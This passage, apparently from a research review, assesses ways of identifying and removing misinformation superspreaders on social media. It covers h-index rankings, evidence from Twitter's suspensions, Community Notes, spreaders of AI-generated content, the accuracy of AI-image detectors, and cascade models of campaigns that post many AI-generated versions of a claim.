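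Popularity performed poorly, as deleting the ten most followed accounts removed almost no misinformation. Follower count is the closest measure here to number of connections, which works well in epidemic models, but it doesn't show whether an account will post misinformation. An account with millions of followers that linked to a dubious site once may never do so again. Bot Score performed even worse, with most of the misinformation remaining after DeVerna and colleagues had deleted more than 2,000 accounts. Bots seldom wrote the posts that spread, although they may have helped to spread them.

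The h-index and Influence worked equally well for the first 50 deletions. DeVerna and colleagues prefer the h-index because the accounts it picks devote more of their posting to low-credibility sites. But those sites made up only 7 per cent of the links shared by the median account on the h-index list, compared with 3 per cent for the Influence list.

Kramer, Greve and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Superspreaders*, tested 27 ways of ranking accounts, using tweets from 2020 that endorsed conspiracy theories. Some rankings added up an account's retweets, likes, replies or quotes, some averaged them per tweet, and some gave extra weight to tweets that a prominent account had reshared. The h-index did best for very short lists. Its top seven accounts, 0.1 per cent of the total, were responsible for 12.35 per cent of the conspiracy tweets, compared with 13.43 per cent for the best possible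 seven. The per-tweet averages did worst, probably because an average can rank an account with one popular tweet above an account with a hundred.

Kramer and colleagues found less concentration (seven accounts responsible for 12 per cent) than DeVerna and colleagues (ten responsible for 35 per cent). But Twitter had removed many conspiracy accounts before the data were collected, so the worst offenders may be missing from Kramer's sample. Kramer and colleagues also ranked and deleted accounts within the same set of tweets, whereas DeVerna and colleagues had to predict future spread.

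### Recent behaviour, and accounts that only reshare

An h-index can be out of date. Verdolotti, Luceri and Giordano (2025), in *Predicting, Evaluating, and Explaining Top Misinformation Spreaders via Archetypal User Behavior*, calculate a separate h-index for each fortnight and blend it with the account's previous score:

new score = 0.5 × previous score + 0.5 × this fortnight's h-index

An account with fortnightly values of 8, 8, 0 and 0 ends with a score of 2. An account with values of 0, 0, 6 and 6 ends with 4.5 and ranks higher, even though its highest value was lower.

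They tested this time-aware h-index on Italian tweets about Covid vaccines, using the first 80 per cent of the reshares to rank accounts and the last 20 per cent to test the ranking. They also trained a machine-learning model that combined the index with other measures of behaviour. The table shows the percentage of misinformation reshares eliminated by removing the top accounts on each list.

| Accounts deleted | Machine learning | Time-aware h-index | Plain h-index | Influence |
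|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.0 | 33.3 | 32.6 | 32.6 |
| 10 | 45.8 | 45.8 | 40.4 | 40.4 |
| 20 | 49.0 | 52.8 | 43.7 | 43.2 |
| 100 | 62.3 | 60.0 | 66.7 | 66.9 |
| 1,000 | 81.8 | 82.4 | 81.7 | 82.7 |

Rankings that accounted for timing did better than plain rankings for lists of ten or twenty accounts, but worse for lists of a hundred. These differences are small compared with how concentrated the resharing was. By every method, three accounts were involved in about a third of the reshares.

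Verdolotti and colleagues counted both the reshares a deleted account had made and those it had received, so their percentages are not directly comparable with those from DeVerna and colleagues. They counted both to capture three kinds of behaviour, which can overlap in a single account. Superspreaders write posts that many others reshare. Amplifiers write little and reshare a great deal. Coordinated accounts reshare the same material as one another. In the machine-learning model, measures of superspreading largely determined the top ten places. Between places 100 and 1,000, the number of misleading posts an account had reshared mattered most, and signs of coordination mattered more than they had at the top. A short list therefore consists mainly of superspreaders, and lengthening it adds more accounts that mainly reshare other people's posts.

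Relays can be much harder to stop by removing a short list of accounts. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) applies dismantling analysis to 178 coordinated accounts that had reshared 12 misleading posts a total of 237 times. Eight of the accounts had each reshared five of the posts, but 147 had reshared only one. Deleting the ten most active accounts would have removed 20 per cent of the reshares, and removing half would have required deleting 60 accounts. Taking down the 12 posts would have removed all the reshares.

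Ranking accounts by their past record also misses those that have none. In the data that DeVerna and colleagues used, about 13 per cent of the reshares of low-credibility posts from March to October went to accounts that had written no such posts in January or February. In the Italian data, the share was 2.9 per cent over a shorter test period. Accounts without a record are hard to catch early. CounterSpread, a program for detecting misinformation spreaders, found none of them in the first period of one test and 3.8 per cent by the fifth, according to Siddique, Bewong and colleagues (2026), in *SMSD*. They add that a simple count of false posts can label someone a spreader for sharing a claim to debunk it.

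### What dismantling analysis leaves out

Dismantling analysis starts from a record of what happened, removes the reshares that belong to the deleted accounts, and leaves everything else unchanged. Suppose two accounts link to the same article, and the first gets 100 reshares because it posted an hour earlier. If that account is deleted, the analysis counts 100 fewer reshares, but many of those 100 people might have reshared the link from the second account instead. Such replacement is especially easy for the material in most of these studies, because suspending an account does not take down the article it linked to.

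The analysis can also underestimate the effect of removing superspreaders. When someone reads a superspreader's post and writes their own version, the records attribute the new cascade to that person, even though it might never have begun without the superspreader.

A short formula puts the two errors together:

actual reduction = a × (1 − s) + d

Here *a* is the fraction of all reshares attributed in the records to the removed accounts, and *s* is the fraction of those reshares that other accounts would have attracted instead. *d* is the further reduction in what everyone else spreads, as a fraction of the original total. If the removals provoke other people into posting more, *d* is negative. Dismantling analysis measures *a* and treats *s* and *d* as zero.

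For the ten accounts that DeVerna and colleagues found, *a* = 34.6 per cent. If other accounts had made up half of the loss, misinformation would have fallen by 17 per cent. If angry supporters had also added reshares equal to 20 per cent of the original total, it would have risen by about 3 per cent. These values of *s* and *d* are invented, and the real ones cannot be estimated from dismantling studies. Verdolotti and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not show how removing one user would affect what others do.

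The concentration figures are still a good guide to which accounts a moderator should examine first. However, they measure responsibility for past spread, and measuring the effect of removal requires data on accounts that a platform actually removed.

### The accounts Twitter left alone

The rankings matched Twitter's own decisions fairly well. DeVerna and colleagues found that Twitter had suspended 111 of the 250 accounts at the top of their h-index and Influence lists. The accounts it had not suspended included those of Donald Trump Jr., several low-credibility news outlets, and both main American political parties.

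Prominent accounts were much less likely to have been suspended. Twitter had verified 48 of the 250 accounts (19 per cent), but only 3 per cent of the suspended ones. It had therefore suspended roughly three of the 48 verified accounts, compared with more than half of the others. Accounts with over 150,000 followers were also less likely to have been suspended. Yet superspreaders with more followers tended to be responsible for more of the later reshares (rank correlation 0.42).

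DeVerna and colleagues suggest that platforms may be reluctant to suspend well-known people for fear of bad publicity and political pressure. This seems plausible, and they cite internal documents showing that Facebook exempted high-profile users from some of its rules. However, linking to a low-credibility site does not in itself break the rules, and prominent people may have taken more care to follow them because they have more to lose. The data do not distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a platform that suspends only obscure superspreaders will achieve less than a dismantling curve predicts, because the curve assumes that the platform removes the top spreaders first.

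Enforcement was also often limited or late. *Too Little, Too Late* (2025) reports that Twitter's measures had affected about a sixth of a sample of misleading tweets about the Russo-Ukrainian conflict, and that Twitter had flagged only one of them for breaking its rules. By December 2021, Twitter had suspended 23 per cent of the supersharers that Baribi-Bartov and colleagues identified in the 2020 election. About 85 per cent of those suspensions came in January 2021, two months after the vote.

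### The suspensions of January 2021

On 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the US Capitol, Twitter suspended President Trump and began removing about 70,000 associated accounts. These removals are the closest thing to a large-scale test of removing top spreaders. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, McCabe and colleagues found that people who had followed the suspended accounts tended to share less misinformation afterwards.

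This is better evidence than a dismantling analysis because those followers could have found the same material elsewhere. If other accounts had fully replaced the missing material, the followers' sharing should not have fallen. The result suggests that *s* in the formula was below 1, that *d* was positive, or both.

The timing of the suspensions makes their effect hard to isolate. The attack shocked many people, and some may have stopped repeating claims about a stolen election whatever Twitter did. Joe Biden took office less than two weeks after the suspensions, which gave people less reason to repeat those claims. Comparing followers before and after 8 January mixes the effects of these events and the suspensions, a problem McCabe and colleagues discuss at length. The fall in sharing is well established, but it is unclear how much of it Twitter caused.

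Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, tried to separate the effect of the suspensions from that of the news by comparing Twitter users with Reddit users, who saw the same news but did not experience Twitter's suspensions. They collected 2.9 million tweets, covering January 2020 to January 2022, from 1,778 accounts belonging to people they had surveyed around the 2020 election, and found Reddit accounts that had behaved similarly before the attack. For each platform, they fitted a trend to the period before 8 January and checked whether behaviour jumped on that date and whether the trend changed afterwards.

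Twitter users immediately began linking to more partisan news sites, a shift about as large as the gap between the *Washington Post* and *HuffPost*. They also posted more, especially those with strong views. Over the following year, their links drifted back towards the centre. The matched Reddit accounts immediately became less extreme, and their longer trend did not change. The contrast suggests that the suspensions provoked a reaction on Twitter that the attack alone did not.

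The later drift towards the centre is harder to interpret because a quarter of the 1,778 accounts had left, gone quiet or lost their access by April 2022. Conservatives were more likely to be among them, so their absence may partly explain why Twitter's remaining users looked more moderate. Some of the missing users may have continued elsewhere. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* reports that people moved to other fringe networks when Parler went offline in January 2021. Buntain and Snegovaya also measured how partisan people's news sources were, not how accurate, so their results are only indirect evidence about misinformation.

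### Two years of removing vaccine misinformation

The longest study of removals is less encouraging. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 400 million tweets about Covid vaccines, posted by 6.7 million accounts between February 2020 and December 2022. Twitter began removing false claims about the vaccines in late December 2020. In March 2021 it added a "five strikes" policy, under which repeat offenders eventually lost their accounts. Broniatowski and colleagues sorted the accounts into 25 communities by who retweeted whom. For each community, they forecast what would have happened without the policies and compared that with what did. They also compared vaccine-sceptical communities with ones that promoted vaccination.

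Removal seemed to work when only the communities that Twitter had targeted were considered. One contained the most prominent American vaccine sceptics, including half of the "Disinformation Dozen", twelve people whom a campaign group had blamed for most anti-vaccine material online. The odds that a tweet came from this community fell to a third of the forecast in the first phase, and were still about a fifth below it under the five-strikes policy. After the January suspensions, the odds for the community around President Trump fell to 0.14 times the forecast. At that ratio, a community forecast to produce 10 per cent of tweets would have produced about 1.5 per cent.

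Neighbouring communities grew at the same time. Under the five-strikes policy, the odds for right-wing influencers were 3.6 times the forecast, and for right-wing commentators 2.7 times. Vaccine sceptics in Canada and a community of sceptical doctors increased roughly fivefold. Sceptical communities' share of the tweets rose from about 25 per cent before the policies to about 60 per cent by the end of 2022. Their tweets were also retweeted more, from about once per 500 followers to once per 200, and by the end they were linking to less reliable sites.

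A dismantling analysis would have counted the fall among the prominent sceptics but not the growth around them. Broniatowski and colleagues tentatively attribute that growth to a backlash, because sceptical accounts increasingly wrote about civil liberties and censorship. A simpler possible explanation is that people who already wanted vaccine-sceptical content turned to the accounts still posting it. Anyone on Twitter can retweet anyone else, so readers can easily find the same ideas through other accounts. Broniatowski and colleagues argue that this makes Twitter harder to moderate than Reddit, where separate communities have their own moderators. Several studies have found that bans worked better on Reddit, but they covered different subjects and measured different outcomes, so the comparison between platforms is suggestive at best.

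Broniatowski and colleagues describe their results as associations, which leaves open whether the removals backfired. They argue that no other event is likely to explain the results, because it would have had to affect sceptics almost exclusively and last for two years. One gradual change might fit that description. Once people had been vaccinated, they had less reason to keep tweeting about it, while committed sceptics carried on. That would raise the sceptics' share of the conversation even if they tweeted no more than before. It would less easily explain why each sceptical tweet got more retweets per follower.

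The study's second analysis related the outcomes to the number of posts and accounts that Twitter said it had removed each month, and its results largely matched those of the first. But Twitter may have removed more in the months when there was more to remove, in which case the growth would have caused the removals. The study is strong evidence that two years of enforcement did not shrink vaccine scepticism on Twitter, but weaker evidence that enforcement made things worse, since nobody knows how large the sceptical communities would have become without it.

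When Twitter reversed Trump's suspension in November 2022, the odds for his community rose to 1.85 times the forecast. Twitter also stopped enforcing its rules on medical misinformation that month, so either change could have caused the rise.

A platform could run a much cleaner test by taking superspreaders it has already decided to suspend and suspending them in random order, a few weeks apart. It could then compare what followers of the suspended accounts see and share with what followers of the accounts still awaiting suspension see and share. This would measure replacement directly, but it would miss a backlash that spread across the whole platform.

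### Corrections instead of removals

Public correction is milder than removing an account, and it could reduce later misinformation if the author loses followers or is embarrassed into taking more care. On X, users write and rate fact-checks called Community Notes, which appear beneath misleading posts. Researchers have looked for both effects and found neither.

*Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) reports that fact-checking notes caused no meaningful loss of followers for the accounts whose posts received them. The study covers 3,516 posts that received a note between March and September 2024. The researchers recorded each account's follower count daily for 21 days around the post. Because notes appeared after different delays, the researchers could compare accounts whose posts already had a note with accounts whose posts would get one later.

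*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) finds no detectable change in corrected users' later behavior, whether their accounts were verified or unverified, new or old, or had large or small followings. A fact-checking note may still slow the spread of the post it appears under, but the user keeps the audience and the habit of introducing misleading posts that make an account a superspreader.

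## Do the same kinds of accounts spread AI-generated material?

Most of the data on superspreaders predate the wide use of generative AI. Two later studies of AI-generated posts on X have findings that seem to conflict. In one, a small group of accounts shared most of the AI-generated material, much as a small group had shared most of the fake news. In the other, misleading AI-generated posts tended to come from accounts with fewer followers and fewer flagged posts than accounts that posted other misleading content.

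### Who shared the most before the 2024 election

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, analysed 24.7 million tweets and 2.5 million images about the US presidential election, from July to September 2024. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether each image was AI-generated. To classify the text, they trained RoBERTa, a smaller language model, on 12,000 tweets written by people and 12,000 imitations by newer AI models. They classed 12.3 per cent of the images and 1.4 per cent of the tweets as AI-generated.

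About 10 per cent of image sharers accounted for 80 per cent of the AI images, and about 3 per cent of text sharers accounted for 80 per cent of the AI text. These must be percentages of everyone who shared any images or text about the election, not just of those who shared AI material. About 171,000 accounts shared roughly 339,000 AI tweets. If 3 per cent of those accounts had shared 80 per cent of the tweets, the other 166,000 would have shared only 68,000 between them, which is impossible because each shared at least one. Among accounts that shared at least one AI image, about 43 per cent accounted for 80 per cent of the AI images. The equivalent figure for AI text was more than half.

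AI material was thus much less concentrated than fake news, where 0.3 per cent of a panel of voters posted 80 per cent of the links. Chen and colleagues also note that AI material was less skewed.

They then ranked accounts by an h-index that counted AI-generated posts instead of misleading ones, and called the top 1 per cent superspreaders: 128 accounts for images and 175 for text. About 83 per cent of the image superspreaders subscribed to X Premium, which gives an account priority in replies and searches. Among image superspreaders with clear political views, 64 leaned right and 24 left, while the text superspreaders were almost evenly split, at 77 to 74. Superspreaders of both kinds behaved more like bots than other accounts that shared AI material did. The bot scores of the image superspreaders clustered around 0.2 and 0.6, so the group probably mixes ordinary users with automated accounts.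 The bot-detection program could score only accounts created before May 2023, which leaves out about a quarter of the image superspreaders.

None of this measures deception. A cartoon of a candidate riding a lion counts the same as a forged news photograph.

### Who wrote the misleading posts

In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) collected 82,076 posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025 that people had judged misleading. Each had a Community Note that other contributors had rated helpful. These notes often explain that a picture or video is fake, so the researchers used a language model to identify AI-generated posts from the text of the notes. It classified 6,024 posts (7.3 per cent) as AI-generated.

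| | AI-generated misleading posts | Other misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean followers | 596,041 | 881,884 |
| Mean account age | 6.9 years | 8.3 years |
| Flagged posts per author | 1.44 | 2.43 |
| Posts about entertainment | 18.7% | 9.9% |
| Posts rated low in believability | 76.8% | 61.5% |

The AI-generated posts nevertheless reached more people. On average they received 40 per cent more views, 17 per cent more reposts and 48 per cent more likes. Their subjects or their heavier use of images and video could explain some of the difference, so Drolsbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed for topic, tone, type of media, follower count, account age and several other differences. The AI-generated posts still had about 12 per cent more views, 16 per cent more reposts and 19 per cent more likes.

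The accounts behind them were smaller, but still averaged 596,041 followers. That mean is a poor guide to the typical account, because a few enormous accounts can raise it a long way. For example, 99 accounts with 1,000 followers each and one with 60 million would average about 601,000. Still, some of these posts came from accounts with very large followings, and a platform that searched only among obscure accounts would miss them.

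### Why both findings can be true

Chen and colleagues measured how much AI-generated material each account shared, true or false. Drolsbach and colleagues looked only at misleading posts with a helpful note and the accounts that posted them. An account that posts forty AI cartoons could therefore be a superspreader in the first study and absent from the second. A typical author in the second study, such as an account that passes off one AI-generated picture as a news photograph, would have shared very little by the first study's measure.

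The two studies' findings are also more similar than they appear from the headline figures. The average account that shared AI images in the election data shared about three of them in three months, so occasional sharers were common there too. Part of the difference between 1.44 and 2.43 flagged posts per author arises because AI-generated posts were a small subset of all the flagged posts, and a small subset usually contains fewer posts per author than the whole. For example, someone with ten flagged posts, one of them AI-generated, may appear among the AI authors with only one post.

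Neither study counted the accounts that a moderator most wants to find, which repeatedly post AI-generated disinformation and get it widely reshared.

### Accounts with one viral fake

An account whose only misleading post is an AI-generated video with 50,000 reshares has an h-index of 1. Ranking by total reshares would place it near the top, but only after the video had spread. Before the account posted the video, both methods would have given it a score of zero.

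Each author had an average of 1.44 flagged AI-generated posts, so 69 per cent of those posts (1 / 1.44) were the author's first in the data. A ranking based on earlier posts of the same kind would have missed all of these. Among other misleading posts, 41 per cent were the author's first.

The 69 per cent probably overstates the problem. Some of those accounts would have posted misleading material without AI before, and a ranking based on all misleading posts would include those earlier posts. The figure also counts posts, not reshares. In the tweets that DeVerna and colleagues ranked, accounts without a record received only about 13 per cent of the later reshares, so newcomers may account for a smaller share of reach than of posts. Long records are rare, though. In *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty*, only about 1.8 per cent of the users who received notes had more than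 ten.

### More likes than reposts

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) introduces CONVEX, the largest dataset on misleading images and videos, built from Community Notes on X. It pairs notes with about 66,000 image posts and 86,000 video posts, and includes many notes that never gained enough support to appear on X. A combination of keywords and an AI model sorted the posts into three groups: AI-generated, edited, and miscaptioned, meaning a real image or video with a false description. Miscaptioning, which requires no AI, was the most common type, accounting for 60 per cent of the image posts and 76 per cent of the video posts.

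To see which kind went viral, Chrysidis and colleagues took the top 1 per cent of posts each month by total likes, reposts and replies, and calculated

virality share = a group's share of viral posts / its share of all posts

A value of 1 means that a group is as common among viral posts as it is overall. AI-generated images averaged 1.56 and AI-generated videos 1.25, while miscaptioned posts were slightly below 1. AI-generated posts made up about 16 per cent of the image set, so a value of 1.56 would make them roughly a quarter of the viral images.

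Much of that attention came from likes. AI-generated posts drew fewer reposts and replies relative to their likes than miscaptioned posts did. This fits the raw averages from Drolsbach and colleagues, where the advantage in likes was almost three times the advantage in reposts. In an epidemic model, likes don't contribute to spread, because only people who share an item can pass it on. However, a recommendation feed may show a liked post to more people.

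The median time to a first note was 11.3 hours for AI-generated videos and 9.1 hours for miscaptioned ones. But raters agreed more readily on notes about AI-generated videos, reaching a verdict on a note for about 36 per cent of them, compared with 30 per cent of the miscaptioned videos. A likely reason is that visible flaws can show that a video is synthetic, while disproving a false caption may require an argument about context.

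### Which posts get a note

With Community Notes, researchers don't have to decide for themselves which posts are misleading. But a post enters the data only if somebody notices it and writes a note, and Drolsbach and colleagues used only posts with notes that enough raters with differing views had found helpful. Only around 10 per cent of notes reach that threshold, according to *Request a Note* (Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

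Visibility is the main factor that determines which posts enter the data. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system at X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a note effectively needs ten ratings before it can appear. Of the notes still waiting for a verdict, 54 per cent had fewer than ten. A fake that reached 300 people is very unlikely to collect that many, so the data contain almost no information about the many AI-generated posts that failed to spread.

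This filter also distorts comparisons between large and small accounts. A post from an account with five million followers may get a note even if it does badly by that account's standards, while a post from an account with 5,000 followers usually gets one only if it does exceptionally well. Small accounts in the data will therefore look better at going viral than small accounts generally are.

A similar effect could explain some of the advantage of AI-generated posts. Suppose that equal numbers of misleading posts get 20,000, 60,000 and 100,000 views, whether or not they are AI-generated. Contributors write notes on all the posts made without AI, but ignore AI-generated ones below 50,000 views, perhaps because they look like harmless jokes. The flagged AI-generated posts will then average 80,000 views and the others 60,000, even though using AI made no difference to reach. This is plausible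 because AI-generated posts are less believable. They also take longer to receive a first note, which gives them more time to spread freely. Miller and colleagues cite research in which reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note was attached. The 16 per cent advantage in reposts may be real, but it may also come partly or entirely from how posts enter the data.

Comparing posts by the same author, without relying on fact-checkers, avoids some of these problems. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) did this for LinkedIn posts in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, using a program that scores text from 0 (no sign of AI) to 1. Each 0.1 rise in the score was associated with 1.5 per cent more reactions and comments, which would compound to about 16 per cent over the whole scale. Most of the gain disappeared once they accounted for the posts' greater length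 and smaller number of links. The result shows that AI-assisted posts can get more engagement even in a sample not selected by fact-checkers, perhaps for mundane reasons such as length. Because these were ordinary professional posts, it does not show that AI helps falsehoods spread.

Contributors also choose which posts to check partly along partisan lines, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). Chuai and colleagues examined 98,685 posts for which at least five users had requested a note. Contributors were less likely to write one if the post was political, and more likely if its author was a Republican than a Democrat. Drolsbach and colleagues found that accounts posting AI-generated misleading content leaned further right than accounts posting other misleading content, but that pattern partly depends on which posts contributors choose to check.

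Newer data are even harder to compare with older data. X began letting AI programs propose notes in September 2025, and by June 2026 a single program wrote 52 per cent of the notes that appeared, though people still rated them. That program picks promising posts using a model whose inputs include the author's follower count and history of earlier notes. If the program favours authors who have received notes before, repeat offenders will make up more of the data without having become more common on X. The change came after the posts that Drolsbach and colleagues studied, but before the last months of CONVEX.

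### How well detectors work

The alternative is to use software to identify AI-generated posts, as Chen and colleagues did. On their test, GPT-4o had an F1 score, which penalises both missed fakes and false alarms, of 0.96 out of 1. But the test was fairly easy. Two thirds of its AI images came from public collections of work by two well-known generators, DALL-E and Midjourney, and its other images were a random sample from the web.

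Chrysidis and colleagues tested six detectors on about 21,700 images that had circulated on X, half of them AI-generated and half authentic but miscaptioned. None of the six got more than 70 per cent right, where guessing would get 50. They also missed more of the newer fakes:

| Detector | AI images caught, early 2023 | AI images caught, late 2025 | Authentic images wrongly flagged, all years |
|---|---|---|---|
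| RINE (specialised) | 74.7% | 39.3% | 30.5% |
| BFree (specialised) | 70.7% | 41.7% | 27.8% |
| Gemma 3 (general AI model) | 82.2% | 62.2% | 31.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (general AI model) | 61.1% | 45.7% | 21.2% |

False alarms stayed fairly steady, so the detectors lost accuracy mainly because they failed to recognise the output of newer generators. Gemma 3's lead may be overstated, because models from the same family helped label the images.

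False alarms make it hard to rank accounts reliably. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had the fewest, but it still flagged 15 per cent of the authentic images and caught only 55 per cent of the AI-generated ones. Out of 1,000 images, 120 of them AI-generated, it would correctly flag 66 and wrongly flag about 133, so two thirds of the flagged images would be authentic. A news photographer who posted 300 authentic pictures would get about 45 false flags, and could end up with a high h-index for AI-generated posts. The real error rate could be lower, because ordinary photographs may be easier to recognise than the miscaptioned ones in this test, and some of those may have been wrongly labelled.

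The same arithmetic casts doubt on the election figures. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged authentic images as often as GPT-5-mini did, errors alone could account for the 12.3 per cent of images it classed as AI-generated. The text figure is even more sensitive to such errors. If RoBERTa wrongly flagged one human-written tweet in a hundred, nearly three quarters of the tweets it classed as AI-generated would have been written by people. Errors scattered over many accounts would also make AI material look less concentrated than it was.

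AI text is especially difficult to detect in short posts. Wu and colleagues used a program that distinguishes human, AI-edited and AI-generated text with about 90 per cent accuracy, but they excluded posts under 50 words because those contained too little text for the program to analyse. Many posts on X are shorter than that.

### TikTok, YouTube and Facebook

X is the best-studied platform, but AI-generated images and videos make up a larger share of the falsehoods on some other platforms. In Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), professional fact-checkers examined posts from October 2025 in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, sampled so that widely viewed posts were more likely to be included. AI-generated images or videos appeared in 24 per cent of the false or misleading posts on TikTok, 19 per cent on YouTube, 7 per cent on Facebook,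 4.4 per cent on X and 2.6 per cent on Instagram. The fact-checkers did not try to identify AI-written text, so the figures for X and Facebook probably understate the share of posts with AI-generated material. One YouTube channel with 27,800 subscribers posted only videos of the same invented doctor. One of them, containing the claim that honey raises testosterone, had 61,700 views.

Specialised accounts like this one seem to produce most of the AI imagery on TikTok. In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) searched TikTok and Instagram from three European countries for hashtags such as #health and #trump. Two people checked each post by eye because the researchers considered no automatic detector reliable enough. About a quarter of TikTok's top results contained AI imagery, and accounts that posted mainly or only AI content had made over 80 per cent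 of it. AI imagery was much rarer on Instagram, where such accounts had made slightly more than 15 per cent of it. Much of this material was satire or illustration, so the figures describe AI imagery in general rather than disinformation.

The evidence on deceptive accounts is less systematic, but it also suggests that some accounts post AI-generated material repeatedly. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a coordinated network of more than two dozen channels with synthetic presenters and invented headlines. One of its videos reported the destruction of a Ukrainian port that was still standing. Maldita.es (2026) found TikTok accounts that posted fake scenes from current events, apparently to earn money from the platform or sell the accounts. Some of their videos reached 4 million views. Other accounts appear to have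 political motives. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) identified several accounts, apparently run by supporters of the party Reform UK, that created and shared large amounts of AI-generated disinformation, including fake videos of the then prime minister. Many accounts in that study operated openly.

A history-based ranking should therefore work better against these accounts than against the one-off authors on X, provided it does not rely on follower counts. PolitiFact found 11 accounts on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube that mainly posted AI-generated videos of American soldiers, many of them crying. Together, the accounts had about 174,000 followers and 24.9 million views, or 143 views per follower. PolitiFact searched specifically for this kind of account, so the ratio does not represent AI accounts in general, but it shows that a small account's videos can reach far beyond its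 followers.

The number of posts is not a reliable guide to how many views an account gets either. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Accounts*, followed 354 TikTok accounts that specialised in AI content for a month. Together the accounts had 4.5 billion views, and 65 per cent had been on TikTok only since the start of that year. None of the ten accounts that posted most was among the ten with the most views. Across the active accounts, the correlation between posting and views was 0.20, so differences in posting accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in views.

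The busiest account, which imitated news footage, posted 374 videos in the month and drew about 8.8 million views. The most viewed account drew 98 million. But the busiest account had 99 videos with more than 10,000 views, while the most viewed account had only 40, so a score that counts popular posts, as the h-index does, could rank the busiest account higher despite its smaller reach. Ranking by total views would correct that, but it would put mostly harmless accounts at the top. The most viewed accounts in this group specialised in animals, toddlers and clickbait stories, and a platform would still need people to check which of them deceived viewers.

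## What changes when many versions spread at once and a feed decides who sees them?

A standard epidemic model follows one item from one starting point. A campaign using generative AI can post the same claim in a thousand wordings, with different pictures and from different accounts, and each post starts its own cascade. Rumours often spread in several independent cascades before generative AI, and *The spread of true and false news online* (2018) defined a rumour's spread as one or more cascades, each with its own origin. With generative AI, writing another version takes almost no effort.

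### More introductions against smaller cascades

If cascades don't interfere with one another and the sharing ratio R is below 1, s introductions produce s / (1 − R) sharers on average. Removing relays lowers R. If R falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the mean cascade shrinks from 5 sharers to 2, and a campaign that makes 1,000 introductions gets 2,000 sharers instead of 5,000. The campaign can get back to 5,000 sharers by making 2,500 introductions.

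To lower R, a platform has to find the relays and restrict accounts that mostly belong to real people. A campaign that wants to raise s has to generate another 1,500 posts and find accounts to post them from. Finding the accounts is probably harder than generating the posts.

The sum slightly understates how much the platform achieves by cutting R, because it counts the original posters as sharers. If the campaign runs all of those accounts, it wants shares by other people, which number s × R / (1 − R). Cutting R from 0.8 to 0.5 reduces those shares from 4 per introduction to 1, so the campaign needs four times as many introductions to make up the loss.

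| Change in R | Mean cascade, including the original poster | Rise in introductions that restores all sharing | Rise that restores sharing by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.8 | 10 to 5 | 2-fold | 2.25-fold |
| 0.8 to 0.5 | 5 to 2 | 2.5-fold | 4-fold |
| 0.5 to 0.25 | 2 to 1.33 | 1.5-fold | 3-fold |
| 0.8 to 0.2 | 5 to 1.25 | 4-fold | 16-fold |

Which column applies depends on whether the campaign's accounts have real followers, since those followers see the original posts even if nobody reshares them.

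Removing relays can at best reduce R to zero, which still leaves the s original posts, so it can shrink the total by no more than a factor of the mean cascade size. That size can be very small. In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) traced about 1.2 billion postings of links to news, videos, images and petitions on Twitter in 2011 and 2012, and the average cascade had 1.3 sharers. Preventing every reshare would have cut the total by 23 per cent, and 30 per cent more original posts would have restored it. The possible reduction was much larger for the web links for which Gleeson and colleagues measured an R of 0.90, but their data left out posts that nobody reshared. Removing relays therefore works best against a campaign whose posts are already widely reshared.

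A campaign may also care less about average spread than about producing one large cascade. In the data from Goel and colleagues, roughly one cascade in 4,000 reached 100 sharers. At that rate, a campaign with 1,000 introductions has a 22 per cent chance of at least one such cascade, and a campaign with 10,000 has a 92 per cent chance. New accounts with no followers would presumably do worse than the average Twitter user, so these figures overstate the campaign's chances if it relies on such accounts.

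Overlapping audiences also reduce the gain from adding cascades. Suppose each cascade reaches a random 1 per cent of an audience of 10,000. A hundred cascades then make 10,000 contacts but reach only about 6,300 different people, because 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 63 per cent. With 250 cascades, the share reached rises to 92 per cent, so 2.5 times as many cascades reach less than 1.5 times as many people.

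This doesn't preserve the platform's gain, though. If removals shrink each cascade to 0.4 per cent of the audience, 250 cascades that overlap at random still reach 63 per cent of it. Random overlap reduces the value of extra introductions and longer cascades equally, so the campaign still needs 2.5 times as many introductions to offset the shorter cascades. That ratio changes when the overlap isn't random. If all the versions start in one community, they keep reaching the same people, and the claim spreads further only through cascades long enough to reach other communities. Removing the accounts that relay posts to those communities is then worthwhile even if the campaign can post more versions, unless it can also start them there.

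### Versions that compete for attention

People can read only so much, so when one version spreads, another may spread less. Weng, Flammini and colleagues (2012), in *Competition among memes in a world with limited attention*, simulated users who passed messages to one another but paid attention to only some of what they received. Much as on Twitter, a few messages went viral and most hardly spread, even though no message in the simulation was inherently more interesting than any other. The review *Coevolution spreading in complex networks* (2019) describes how posts from followed accounts compete for limited room on a user's screen, and how the competition gets fiercer the less time posts stay there.

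In such a model, s and R are no longer separate quantities. Sreenivasan (2015), in *Information Cascades in Feed-based Networks of Users with Limited Attention*, calculated the sharing ratio from how often people write messages, how often they forward them, and how much of their feed they read. The shorter people's attention spans, the more readily they must forward an item for it to go viral, so a campaign that floods feeds lowers its own R.

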